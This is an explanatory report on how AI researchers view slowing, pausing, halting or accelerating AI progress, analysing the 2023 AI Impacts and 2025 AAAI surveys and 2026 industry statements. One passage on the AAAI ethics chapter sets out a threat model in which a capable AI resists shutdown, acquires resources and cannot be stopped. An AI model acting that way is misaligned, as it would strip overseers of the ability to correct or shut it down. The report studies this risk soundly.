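# AI researchers' views on slowing, pausing or accelerating AI progress

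## What is being asked, and of whom

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast the technology should develop. Some want progress to slow down, or to stop until developers can show that they control the systems they build. Others are content with the current pace or want it to be faster. Governments and the public began to notice these views in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters on the dangers of AI. The debate revived and intensified in 2026, when senior staff at the companies that build the most powerful systems publicly asked for a way to control the pace of their own work.

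Researchers' opinions cannot settle how fast AI should progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a large survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023, and notes that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Many may also know little about the non-technical forces that shape the technology. But they know how AI works and how it has developed so far, so their guesses are among the better informed.

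The evidence comes from questionnaires, interviews, open letters and statements by company staff. The people who collected it asked different groups different questions, so percentages from different sources are often not comparable.

### Slower, paused, halted or faster

Public debate tends to run together four proposals:

- A slowdown means that development continues at a lower rate. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040 by slowing the research that leads to it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.
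- A pause is a stop for a limited time or until some condition is met, usually for the largest systems only. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a pause of six months in March 2023.
- A halt stops a whole line of research until researchers can show that its products are controllable. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society, put a halt of this kind to its community in a survey published in 2025.
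- Acceleration means a higher rate than the present one. A respondent who ticked "much faster" in the AI Impacts survey was choosing it.

A researcher may well support a pause but not a halt. The same person may accept a six-month delay for a few very large systems but oppose closing the entire field until someone solves the problem of control, which could take decades.

A vote against one proposal also doesn't show what the respondent thinks of the others. Someone who rejects a halt may still want a slowdown, and someone who sees no need for a slowdown may not want to go faster either. The combined share of respondents who choose the current speed or a higher one ("current-or-faster") therefore includes both people who want faster progress and people who want no change.

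Another term, "pacing", came into use in 2026. It means deliberately setting the rate at which the most capable systems advance, whether that rate is low or high. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

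It also matters who would have to slow down. The AI Impacts survey told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to fear that a cautious company or country would fall behind a reckless one. In practice, that fear is hard to remove. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage. A researcher could consistently prefer slower progress worldwide but oppose a rule that bound only American companies, or only their own employer.

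### The technology in question

Most of the recent argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Which systems qualify changes over time. A pause on frontier systems in 2023 would have covered models that many companies could match or surpass by 2026. It would have left the rest of AI research, from medical imaging to logistics, largely unaffected.

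Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though the term has no agreed formal definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses it for AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). People who disagree about halting "AGI research" may therefore be thinking of quite different things.

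AI Impacts avoided the term AGI and instead defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is part of the job. This definition is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers.

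Small changes in wording can greatly change survey answers, which is a reason for caution about questions on the speed of AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible and others when machines could take over every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about seventy years.

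Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers. It bears on the speed of AI progress because AI systems would then help to build their own successors. The AI Impacts survey presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* stated that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

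If they are right, "the current speed" is unstable, and a respondent who liked the speed of October 2023 might need to support some kind of brake to keep it.

Two other terms recur in the surveys. "AI safety research" is research aimed mainly at reducing the risks from AI rather than making it more capable. An "extinction-level outcome" is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A researcher can want more safety research, or fear an extinction-level outcome, without favoring a particular speed of AI progress.

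### Preferring, supporting and signing

Some sources record which speed of AI progress a person would like to see. The AI Impacts question, for example, asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. It did not ask about passing, enforcing or paying for a law to bring that rate about. A respondent could prefer a particular rate and still believe that every available way of achieving it would do harm.

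Support for a policy is a different matter, because a policy specifies who must act and usually under what condition. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal under which AI developers would stop work when tests reveal dangerous abilities, cites an earlier, small survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that companies working towards AGI should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Even someone who wants AI as soon as possible can easily agree to such a rule, since it requires no pause until a test reveals something alarming.

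A signature on a public statement shows that a person was willing to endorse words that somebody else usually wrote. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that hundreds of leading researchers signed it, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The statement took no position on how fast AI should progress, so the heads of three companies racing to build advanced AI could sign it without committing to slow down.

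The personal comments beneath *Pacing the Frontier* show that its signature count includes people with different views. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went well beyond the wording he had signed, writing that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, gave the more limited reason that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. In a later copy of the statement, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, endorsed the approach but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

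The early copy lists 1,171 names and the later one 1,386. Neither number comes with a total to compare it against, so the share of employees who signed is unknown. The lists leave out employees who disagreed, those who agreed but feared for their jobs, and those who never saw the text.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

In the broadest sense an AI researcher is anyone who does or publishes AI research. Each source draws the line somewhere else.

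AI Impacts drew its survey respondents from people who had published during the previous year in one of six leading venues, five conferences and a journal. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) took part. This method includes people whose work has little to do with frontier systems and misses engineers and scientists whose employers keep their results private.

AAAI (2025) surveyed the association's own community and received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. About 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave a corporate research environment. Just over half were in North America. The report also notes that scale and cost keep universities from producing today's leading models. Most respondents were therefore judging frontier work from outside.

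Both surveys are subject to self-selection bias because people chose whether to answer. Respondents to the AAAI survey also chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with a physical body), and the chapter on embodied AI includes a warning about this bias. Each chapter's percentages are shares of those who picked its theme, and people with strong feelings about AGI may have been the most likely to pick AGI.

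Grace and colleagues took more precautions. They paid participants and revealed little about the survey's content beforehand, so that people with a cause would have less reason to take part. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, and 10.3% about its social effects. This is somewhat reassuring, because respondents who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher odds of an extremely bad outcome. The 85% of invited researchers who did not respond might still have answered differently.

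Statements by company staff have no sampling frame. The thousand or so signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* describe themselves as employees of frontier AI companies, and not all of them are AI researchers. Many are eminent researchers, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but the list also includes Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Anthropic's head of public benefit.

There are good reasons to expect these groups to differ, but it is hard to guess in which direction. Company staff may see systems before the public does, which can alarm them as easily as impress them, and they earn their living from AI progress. Academics lack that early access and usually don't have the same stake. The AAAI report says that AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after several "winters", when the field had promised too much and lost credibility. This habit may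 hold academics back from long-range warnings, though the report adds that a good number of leading academics have recently broken with it and signed statements such as the 2023 pause letter.

Direct comparisons are rare. Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey in which people working in the AI industry were somewhat more willing than the British public to let companies train on any publicly available data (25% against 20%), while academics agreed with the public. On the speed of development, the same survey found that researchers who believed AGI to be inevitable were more likely to favour moving fast, so researchers' expectations of the technology may matter as much as who employs them.

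### From 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, 35% of the AI Impacts respondents preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% something faster. In the AAAI survey, published in March 2025, 70% opposed a halt, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The two surveys used different questions and different groups, so their results don't establish a trend. The public calls from inside the companies came in 2026. The pacing statement appeared in July, and in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin traced the alarm to a series of incidents and to researchers' warnings about self-improving AI, but thought the companies'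 competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in early November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

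## The 2023 AI Impacts question on the speed of progress

The October 2023 split between slower, current and faster progress comes from one multiple-choice question in a much longer questionnaire. Summaries of the answers can easily mislead, partly because of the question's wording and partly because far fewer than the survey's 2,778 respondents answered it.

### Who took part

The survey was the third in a series. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and tried to reach everyone who had published at any of the six venues in 2022. They collected about 21,800 names and found e-mail addresses for 20,066. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, which left 18,459 potential respondents. At least one question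 was answered by 2,778 of them (15%).

The wider list of venues seems to have made little difference to the mix of opinions. The 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held views very similar to those of the full sample.

The survey ran from 5 October 2023, when it was first announced, to 24 October. On 11 October, Grace and colleagues sent the questionnaire to two pilot groups of about 1,000 people each, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone and sent the remaining invitations on 15 October. Most people therefore had nine days to complete the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

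To keep the survey that short, the team assigned most questions to random subsets of respondents, so the number of answers varies widely. For example, 2,704 people judged the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while 1,329 gave an opinion on the priority of safety research. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a web page that lists the results by question, reports 675 responses to the question on speed. A random quarter of the respondents still represents all of them fairly, but with a larger margin of error.

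### Checks for participation bias

A response rate of 15% is not unusual for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. With any such rate, those who answered may think differently from those who didn't.

The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. But the e-mails linked to earlier rounds of the survey and named some of the people behind it, so a curious recipient could work out what the survey would ask.

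Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, career stage, citations and employer. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

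Such gaps matter little if the groups hold similar views. They mostly agreed about when HLMI would arrive and what its consequences would be. But women tended to expect less extreme outcomes in either direction, and respondents who did their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Employer and seniority made little difference to how people rated the risk of a very bad outcome.

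It is unclear whether the same holds for the speed of progress, because Grace and colleagues did not report this check for that question. They also give no breakdown of the answers by region, seniority or employer. The shortage of industry researchers is the most troublesome gap, because a change of speed would directly affect the work of many of them. The anonymised responses are public, so a breakdown is possible, but the groups would be small. Even if the sample were split into two equal halves, a difference of less than about seven percentage points in support for slower progress could easily be due to chance.

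### What the question asked

Respondents chose the worldwide pace of AI progress over the following five years that would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". They were told to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally". The options were much slower, somewhat slower, current speed, somewhat faster, much faster and "other".

Because the instruction removes the fear of losing to rivals, the answers measure preferences more directly, but they are a poor guide to what the same people would think of a national law or a single company's promise, where that fear would apply.

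The phrase "all projects equally" also rules out selective slowing. None of the five speeds describes the view of someone who wants the largest general-purpose systems to advance more slowly and AI for medicine to advance faster. A respondent with that view had to choose some average of the two or "other".

Taken literally, the instruction also covers safety research. People often want slower progress because it would give them more time to learn how to control AI systems before they become dangerous. If work on control slows down by the same proportion as everything else, much of that benefit disappears. It is impossible to tell how many respondents read the question this literally, but those who did had less reason to choose "slower" than under a more targeted proposal.

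The five-year limit matters too. The period ran to about October 2028, and the survey's combined forecast gave HLMI only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027, so most respondents were probably thinking about the years before such machines exist. A person could want fast progress in those years, because the systems would be useful and still fairly weak, and much more caution later. The question would have been more alarming to someone who expected HLMI within five years.

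The question also covered only five years, so "slower" was a modest request and didn't imply that advanced AI should never arrive. A six-month pause would take up a tenth of that period, so someone who supported one could reasonably have chosen "somewhat slower". For a five-year halt, the closest answer was "much slower" or "other".

The question left "current speed" undefined. In the same survey, 60% of respondents said that their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17% said the first half. If progress was already accelerating, keeping the current speed could mean either holding the rate at its October 2023 level or letting it continue to rise as before, which would result in quite different amounts of progress by 2028.

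Respondents' expectations would also have affected what they took the current speed to be. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast put AI systems able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper about 19 years away. People who expected research to take that long to automate were approving of a speed they thought left plenty of time to prepare.

Grace and colleagues report only one version of the speed question, but they asked for forecasts in two ways and got very different answers. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. A preference on a five-point scale may be less sensitive to wording than a forecast, but without a second version it is hard to know how many people would have answered differently if, for example, the question had asked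 only about frontier systems.

### How they answered

Grace and colleagues report the results as whole percentages, and their earlier preprint gives one decimal place. The percentages are based on 646 people, because the team excluded 29 answers of "other" from the 675 that AI Impacts lists. The published shares confirm this total, since 31 people out of 646 is 4.8%, while no whole number of people out of 675 rounds to 4.8%. The head counts below are calculated from the percentages.

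| Preferred speed over the next five years | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 31 | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 193 | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 174 | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 147 | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 101 | 15.6% |

These results can be summarized in several ways. More researchers wanted faster progress (38%) than slower progress (35%). (The rounded figures for the two "faster" answers add up to 39%, but the exact total is 38.4%.) About 65% did not want a slowdown and about 62% did not want a speed-up, with both figures including those who chose the current speed. About 73% wanted the speed to change, but 80% chose either the current speed or one of the two options next to it.

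All of these statements are correct. They seem to contradict each other because the 27% who chose the current speed can be counted with either side, and whichever side they join then has a majority. A report that "two thirds of AI researchers oppose slowing down" is as accurate as one that says "most AI researchers don't want AI to go faster". When the 646 answers are ordered from slowest to fastest, the median is "current speed".

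Grace and colleagues describe the result more carefully than any of these headlines. They write that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, and that large changes from the current speed were less popular.

Most respondents who favoured slower progress in October 2023 wanted only a mild slowdown. Just 31 of them, or one in seven, wanted much slower progress, while 101 of those who favoured faster progress, about two in five, wanted it much faster. Among the moderate answers, slower progress led by 193 people to 147.

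Strong opposition to AI progress was therefore rare in this sample. Even if all 29 people who answered "other" had wanted to stop AI research altogether, they and the "much slower" group would have made up only 60 of 675 people, or 9%.

### Whether the lead for faster progress is real

The shares of respondents who preferred faster and slower progress differ by 3.7 percentage points. The respondents are a sample, so the gap among all the researchers could be somewhat larger or smaller, or even reversed.

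The size of the likely error can be worked out by scoring each answer. Give a respondent +1 for either of the faster options, −1 for either of the slower ones and 0 for the current speed. The average score is then p1 − p2, where p1 is the share who wanted faster progress and p2 the share who wanted slower. The square of the score is 1 for everyone who wanted a change and 0 for everyone else, so the average of the squares is p1 + p2. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread. Dividing the variance by the number of respondents, n, and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap:

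standard error = √[(p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)²) / n]

With p1 = 0.384 and p2 = 0.347, the numerator is about 0.729. For n = 646, the standard error is 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. The 3.7-point lead is only 1.1 times the standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of about 3 points for slower progress to a lead of about 10 points for faster progress. If the two camps were actually equal in size, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, in more than a quarter of such samples.

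So the lead is indistinguishable from a tie. Grace and colleagues would have needed about 2,000 answers to the speed question, roughly three times as many as they had, for a gap of this size to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Using the survey's full 2,778 respondents in the formula would wrongly shrink the standard error to 1.6 points and make the lead appear significant.

The lead is also smaller than the number of excluded answers. The 29 people who chose "other" may have held all sorts of views, but if all of them had leaned towards slower progress, that side would have been ahead by 253 to 248.

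Some other comparisons are less sensitive to sampling error. The shares who chose the current speed or faster (65%) and the current speed or slower (62%) each have a margin of error of just under 4 points, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain why neither a slowdown nor a speed-up had majority support. It is also very unlikely to explain the lead of "much faster" over "much slower", which is 10.8 points with a standard error of 1.7.

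If the strong answers count double, so that scores run from −2 for "much slower" to +2 for "much faster", the average is +0.15, about three standard errors above zero. By this measure, respondents leaned slightly towards faster progress, despite the tie in the head count. But this scoring assumes that the step from "somewhat" to "much" is as large as the step from "current speed" to "somewhat", and respondents weren't told how far apart the options were. A head count avoids this assumption but ignores how strongly people felt.

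These calculations treat the respondents as a random sample of the field, which they were not, since 85% of the people who could have taken part didn't. The lead for faster progress would vanish if non-respondents preferred slower progress by only two thirds of a percentage point. For a majority of respondents and non-respondents combined to want slower progress, about 53% of non-respondents would have to want it, compared with 35% of respondents. A difference that large is possible but would be surprising, given how similar the various groups were in their views about HLMI.

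### More safety research is a separate wish

Respondents agreed far more about safety research than about speed. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise safety research compared with the present. 70% answered "more" or "much more", 22% wanted about the same, and 8% wanted less.

The figure was 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. The early samples were small, with 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 19-point rise is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The further two-point rise in 2023 is well within the margin of error. AI Impacts reports that about a third of respondents chose "much more" in 2022 and again in 2023, more than double the share in 2016.

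The 2022 round closed on 3 August, before the launch of ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023. Most of the shift towards safety research had therefore already happened when AI risk became a major public topic. In the fourteen months after the round closed, forecasts of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but opinion on this question barely changed.

It may be tempting to read the 70% as support for slowing down. The numbers rule out a close match. Only 35% of respondents to the speed question wanted slower progress. Even if every one of those people also wanted more safety research, they would make up only half of the 70%. The other half, at least, must have been content with the current speed or wanted a higher one. (The two questions went to different numbers of people, but in both cases to random subsets of the same respondents, so the comparison is fair apart from sampling error.)

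The examples of safety research given with the question help to explain why the idea was so popular. They included making algorithms easier for people to interpret, using mathematical proof to check that systems behave as intended, studying long-term existential risks and finding policies that would spread the benefits of AI. Half of the respondents in 2023 also saw an example about measuring and reducing bias, which made no significant difference to the answers. A researcher who wants powerful AI soon has good reason to support much of this work, because unreliable systems are hard to sell and use.

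The question didn't mention any cost either. Society could pay for more safety research with new money and leave all other AI research as it is. If the money or the people had to come from work on capabilities, AI progress would slow somewhat, though perhaps not much. Another question asked respondents to estimate what would have happened over the previous decade if various inputs to AI progress had been only half as large. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that halving researcher effort was among the changes estimated to slow progress least, while a smaller fall in the cost of computing was estimated to slow it most. These estimates suggest that moving some researchers to safety would slow progress relatively little.

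Some people want both slower progress and more safety research, because slowing down would give the research time to catch up. It is equally coherent to think that successful safety research would reduce the need to slow down. A respondent who wants more safety research could therefore hold either view.

Other answers in the survey show that researchers can be concerned about a risk without wanting to act on it. Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system may pursue its goal in ways its makers never wanted. About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet 31% said that working on it today was more valuable than working on other AI problems, and 30% said it was less valuable. Many researchers evidently thought that the problem was serious but could wait, or that other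 problems were serious too. Respondents also gave a median estimate of 5% for an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction, but there was no majority for slower progress.

### Earlier and later rounds

Grace and colleagues give no figures for the speed question from 2016 or 2022, so the 2023 survey can't show whether ChatGPT or that year's open letters made researchers more cautious or more eager. They can report a trend in support for safety research only because they repeated that question.

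The preprint appeared in January 2024 and the journal article in October 2025, two years into the five-year period that the question covered.

Comparisons with more recent figures need care for the same reason. The majority for slowing or stopping frontier development that Sandle reported in November 2026 looks like a large move from the 35% who wanted slower progress in 2023. Opinion may well have shifted a great deal, but part of the difference could come from the 2023 question, which covered all AI projects and offered no option to stop. A researcher who wanted to stop only frontier development would count towards the 2026 majority, but in 2023 would have had no suitable answer except "other", which Grace and colleagues excluded from the results.

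## The 2025 AAAI member survey on halting AGI research

Unlike AI Impacts, the learned society AAAI asked its community directly about halting research, though only research aimed at AGI. The question was a small part of a much wider study of the field. Seventy percent of respondents opposed a halt, but other answers in the study make it hard to interpret their opposition as support for moving quickly.

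### The panel and its survey

Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who was then AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced AI researchers to form a "presidential panel" on the future of AI research. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly in monthly online calls, and met in person for a day in January 2025. Their report has 17 chapters on topics from reasoning and hardware to geopolitics.

The panel included Stuart Russell and the MIT computer scientist Rodney Brooks, a critic of AI hype. A few members worked for companies such as Microsoft and Sony, but none listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Three people from outside the panel contributed to the chapter on AGI: Peter Norvig of Google, Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

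The panel also surveyed AAAI's community, and each chapter ends with a summary of the answers on its topic. A few specialists supplied the arguments in each chapter, while the percentages reflect the answers of community members who chose to reply. The 475 respondents were mainly academics. Most were in North America, with 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. Most listed AI among their primary fields, and some also named neuroscience, medicine, philosophy or economics.

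Rossi's introduction gives the number of replies but not the number of invitations, so readers can't calculate a response rate. It also doesn't mention any check on non-respondents like the one AI Impacts made.

### The answers on AGI

Four of the results on AGI bear on how fast the field should move.

| Proposition | Result |
|---|---|
| Halt research aimed at AGI until people can fully control such systems | 70% opposed |
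| Put AI with an acceptable risk-benefit profile ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI | 77% in favour; 23% put AGI first |
| Place AGI that private companies develop under public ownership or control | 82% in favour |
| Expect "scaling up current approaches" to produce AGI | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |

The panel's summary, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, describes "a cautious yet forward-moving approach" and a preference for responsible development over a race to AGI. The summary is fair, although each answer on its own could support a stronger headline.

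If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% both opposed the halt and supported public ownership or control, since at most 30% did not oppose the halt and at most 18% did not support public ownership or control. By the same arithmetic, at least 47% opposed the halt and also put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI. Many respondents wanted AGI research to remain legal but did not think AGI should be the field's main goal.

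The 77% is a weaker sign of caution than it may look, because a researcher could want to build AGI and also want its benefits to justify its risks. Few people would choose an unacceptable balance of the two. The share who put AGI first is more informative. Only 23% of these mostly academic respondents did so, while the leading companies present AGI as their ultimate aim.

Public ownership also differs from public control. A state that owned an AGI system would decide how to use it, whereas control might involve only licences and inspections. Either would greatly change the position of companies such as OpenAI, but neither would necessarily speed up or slow down AGI development. A government might move more cautiously than a company with investors to repay, or it might move faster because it feared a rival state.

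### Why opposing this halt is compatible with wanting a slowdown

The proposal was to halt a whole line of research, with a very demanding condition for restarting it. News reports did not always convey how demanding the condition was. The Decoder described a pause "until safety mechanisms are in place", which sounds like something a company might achieve in a year or two. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) was closer to the survey, referring to methods for "fully controlling" AGI systems.

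Full control is a higher standard than people apply to most technologies. Regulators approve medicines with known side effects and aircraft that occasionally crash because the benefits are large and the risks are small enough. The "acceptable risk-benefit profile" that 77% of respondents preferred as a goal is roughly the same standard, and a person who applies it to AI would naturally reject a rule that demands full control first.

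There is a serious argument for the stricter standard. Russell and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the panel's chapter on ethics and safety, which sets it out:

1. People find it very hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. The chapter calls this the "King Midas problem", after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.
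2. A highly capable system is therefore likely to pursue objectives that differ from those of the people who built it.
3. Almost any objective is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and acquires resources, so the system has reason to do both.
4. People would be unable to stop it.

If this is right, partial control provides little reassurance, because humanity might not survive the first serious failure. According to the chapter, it would be morally wrong to build AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity.

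But one question in the same chapter is whether anyone can formally verify that an AI system meets safety requirements, or whether this is "hopeless in the age of neural networks". If it is hopeless, a halt "until" people have full control would be permanent. A respondent who opposed a permanent halt could still have accepted a pause of several years.

Halting research aimed at building AGI might also make it harder for researchers to learn how to control it. According to AAAI, most AI researchers five years earlier would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with plain English instructions, such as asking it to answer as a peaceful and wise person would. Developers found this technique by working with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This suggests that some methods of control become available only once there are fairly capable systems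 to try them on. It is not a decisive objection to a halt, however, because the chapter also describes current techniques of this kind as extremely brittle, and researchers could keep studying existing models without building stronger ones.

The scope of the halt is just as uncertain. "Different people mean different things when they talk about AGI," Rossi said in IBM's *Beyond big models*. If AGI research meant only the largest projects at a few companies, a halt would barely affect most respondents. But it could also include work on long-term planning, continual learning and causal reasoning, which the panel considered weaknesses of current systems and which university laboratories commonly study. In the section on reasoning, 47% of respondents thought it essential for AI research to focus on human-level reasoning, and another 41.6% thought it valuable. Many of them could reasonably have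 worried that a halt to "research aimed at AGI" would include their own work.

The 70% who opposed a halt seem to include both researchers who think AGI research should go ahead regardless and researchers who would welcome a worldwide halt but expect secret projects to continue. RTInsights reports that the majority either didn't support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one, but it doesn't give a figure for each reason.

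Others may have rejected how the question framed the danger. The ethics chapter describes researchers who focus on immediate harms, such as discrimination, and suspect that companies talk about extreme outcomes to make their products seem more important and to distract from damage they are already causing. These researchers could favour strict rules for AI companies and still oppose a proposal based on the prospect of uncontrollable AGI.

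The question also did not offer a slower speed, a pause of fixed length, or a stop that would begin only if tests revealed dangerous abilities. A majority could easily have favored a slowdown even though 70% opposed the halt. If the remaining 30% all wanted slower progress, only about three in ten of the halt's opponents would have had to want it too to make a majority. It is not known whether that many did.

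Some of the remaining 30% may have been undecided rather than in favour of a halt. Even so, support close to 30% would be considerable for such a strict proposal. Only about 5% of respondents in the 2023 AI Impacts survey wanted much slower progress, but that question covered all of AI, not just AGI.

### Safety priorities

The answers in the ethics and safety chapter give a better idea of what AAAI's community wanted done about the risks. Respondents could choose several answers to the questions below.

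| Answer | Reported share | Matching head count |
|---|---|---|
| Tackle AI safety with multidisciplinary approaches | 85.5% | 136 of 159 |
| Tackle it through education | 74.38% | 119 of 160 |
| Tackle it through technical research | 71.88% | 115 of 160 |
| Tackle it through regulation | 60.62% | 97 of 160 |
| AI ethics research has too few resources | 57.86% | 92 of 159 |

AAAI gives only percentages for these answers, so the head counts are inferred from the decimals. Because people come in whole numbers, only certain sample sizes can produce a share such as 71.88%. Ten of the chapter's twelve percentages fit a sample of 160, allowing for the last digit to round up or down. The other two fit 159, perhaps because one person skipped those questions. The only other sample size up to 475 that fits the ten is 320, but then all ten head counts would have to be even, which would happen by chance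 about one time in a thousand.

Roughly 160 of the 475 respondents, about a third, probably answered the questions on ethics and safety. They were unusually close to the subject, with 67.5% calling it relevant or very relevant to their own research. Researchers who never think about safety are probably underrepresented.

Support for regulation is notable among people whose work it might restrict. But regulation can mean anything from labels on AI-generated pictures to a limit on the size of new models, and the published percentages don't separate these. None of the strategies in the chapter's summary involves changing the speed of AI progress.

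Their main worries help to explain this. Asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, 75% named misinformation, 58.75% privacy and 49.38% responsibility, which includes who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. Existing systems already raise all three problems. A halt to AGI research would leave those systems in use, so it would do little about fake videos or leaked data. Most respondents (55.63%) also thought that researchers who study short-term concerns should coordinate more with those who study long-term ones, so they were not necessarily dismissing longer-term dangers.

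Respondents disagreed more in their written comments. Some wanted legal accountability and enforceable safety standards. Others thought AI ethics was too vague or too political to achieve much, or argued that more rules would be pointless when companies ignore the existing ones. One complained about students who graduate and then do the opposite of what the world needs.

The margin of error for the halt result also depends on how many people chose the AGI theme. Gizmodo and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* both report the 76% on scaling as a share of all 475 respondents, but respondents picked their themes, so fewer people probably answered the AGI questions. If AGI attracted as few people as embodied AI did (31%, or about 147), the 70% against a halt has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If it attracted as many as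 reasoning did (slightly over 55%, or about 262), the margin is about 5.5 points.

Sampling error is too small to overturn the majority in either case. The sample would have to shrink to about 20 people before the margin of error extended to 50%. Self-selection could matter much more, since the results don't show whether AGI enthusiasts or people who fear AGI were more likely to pick the theme.

### Doubts about scaling, as of early 2025

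Scaling means making AI models of the same general kind larger and training them with more data and computing power. It was the leading companies' main strategy, and their chief executives were optimistic about where it would lead. Fortune (2025) contrasted the survey result with OpenAI's Sam Altman's statement that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei's forecast that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, sided with the sceptics, so the disagreement was not simply between universities and companies.

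RTInsights reports that 84% of respondents also considered neural networks, which learn patterns from data, insufficient for AGI on their own. The main alternative is symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs apply explicit rules and logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes most respondents as wanting to use it heavily. In the survey's section on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning.

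Who was surveyed may explain part of this. AAAI's community has a long tradition of work on logic, planning and search, and people who have spent years on these methods are likely to see a future for them. The panel's chapter on reasoning includes a plea for better communication of the successes of formal methods.

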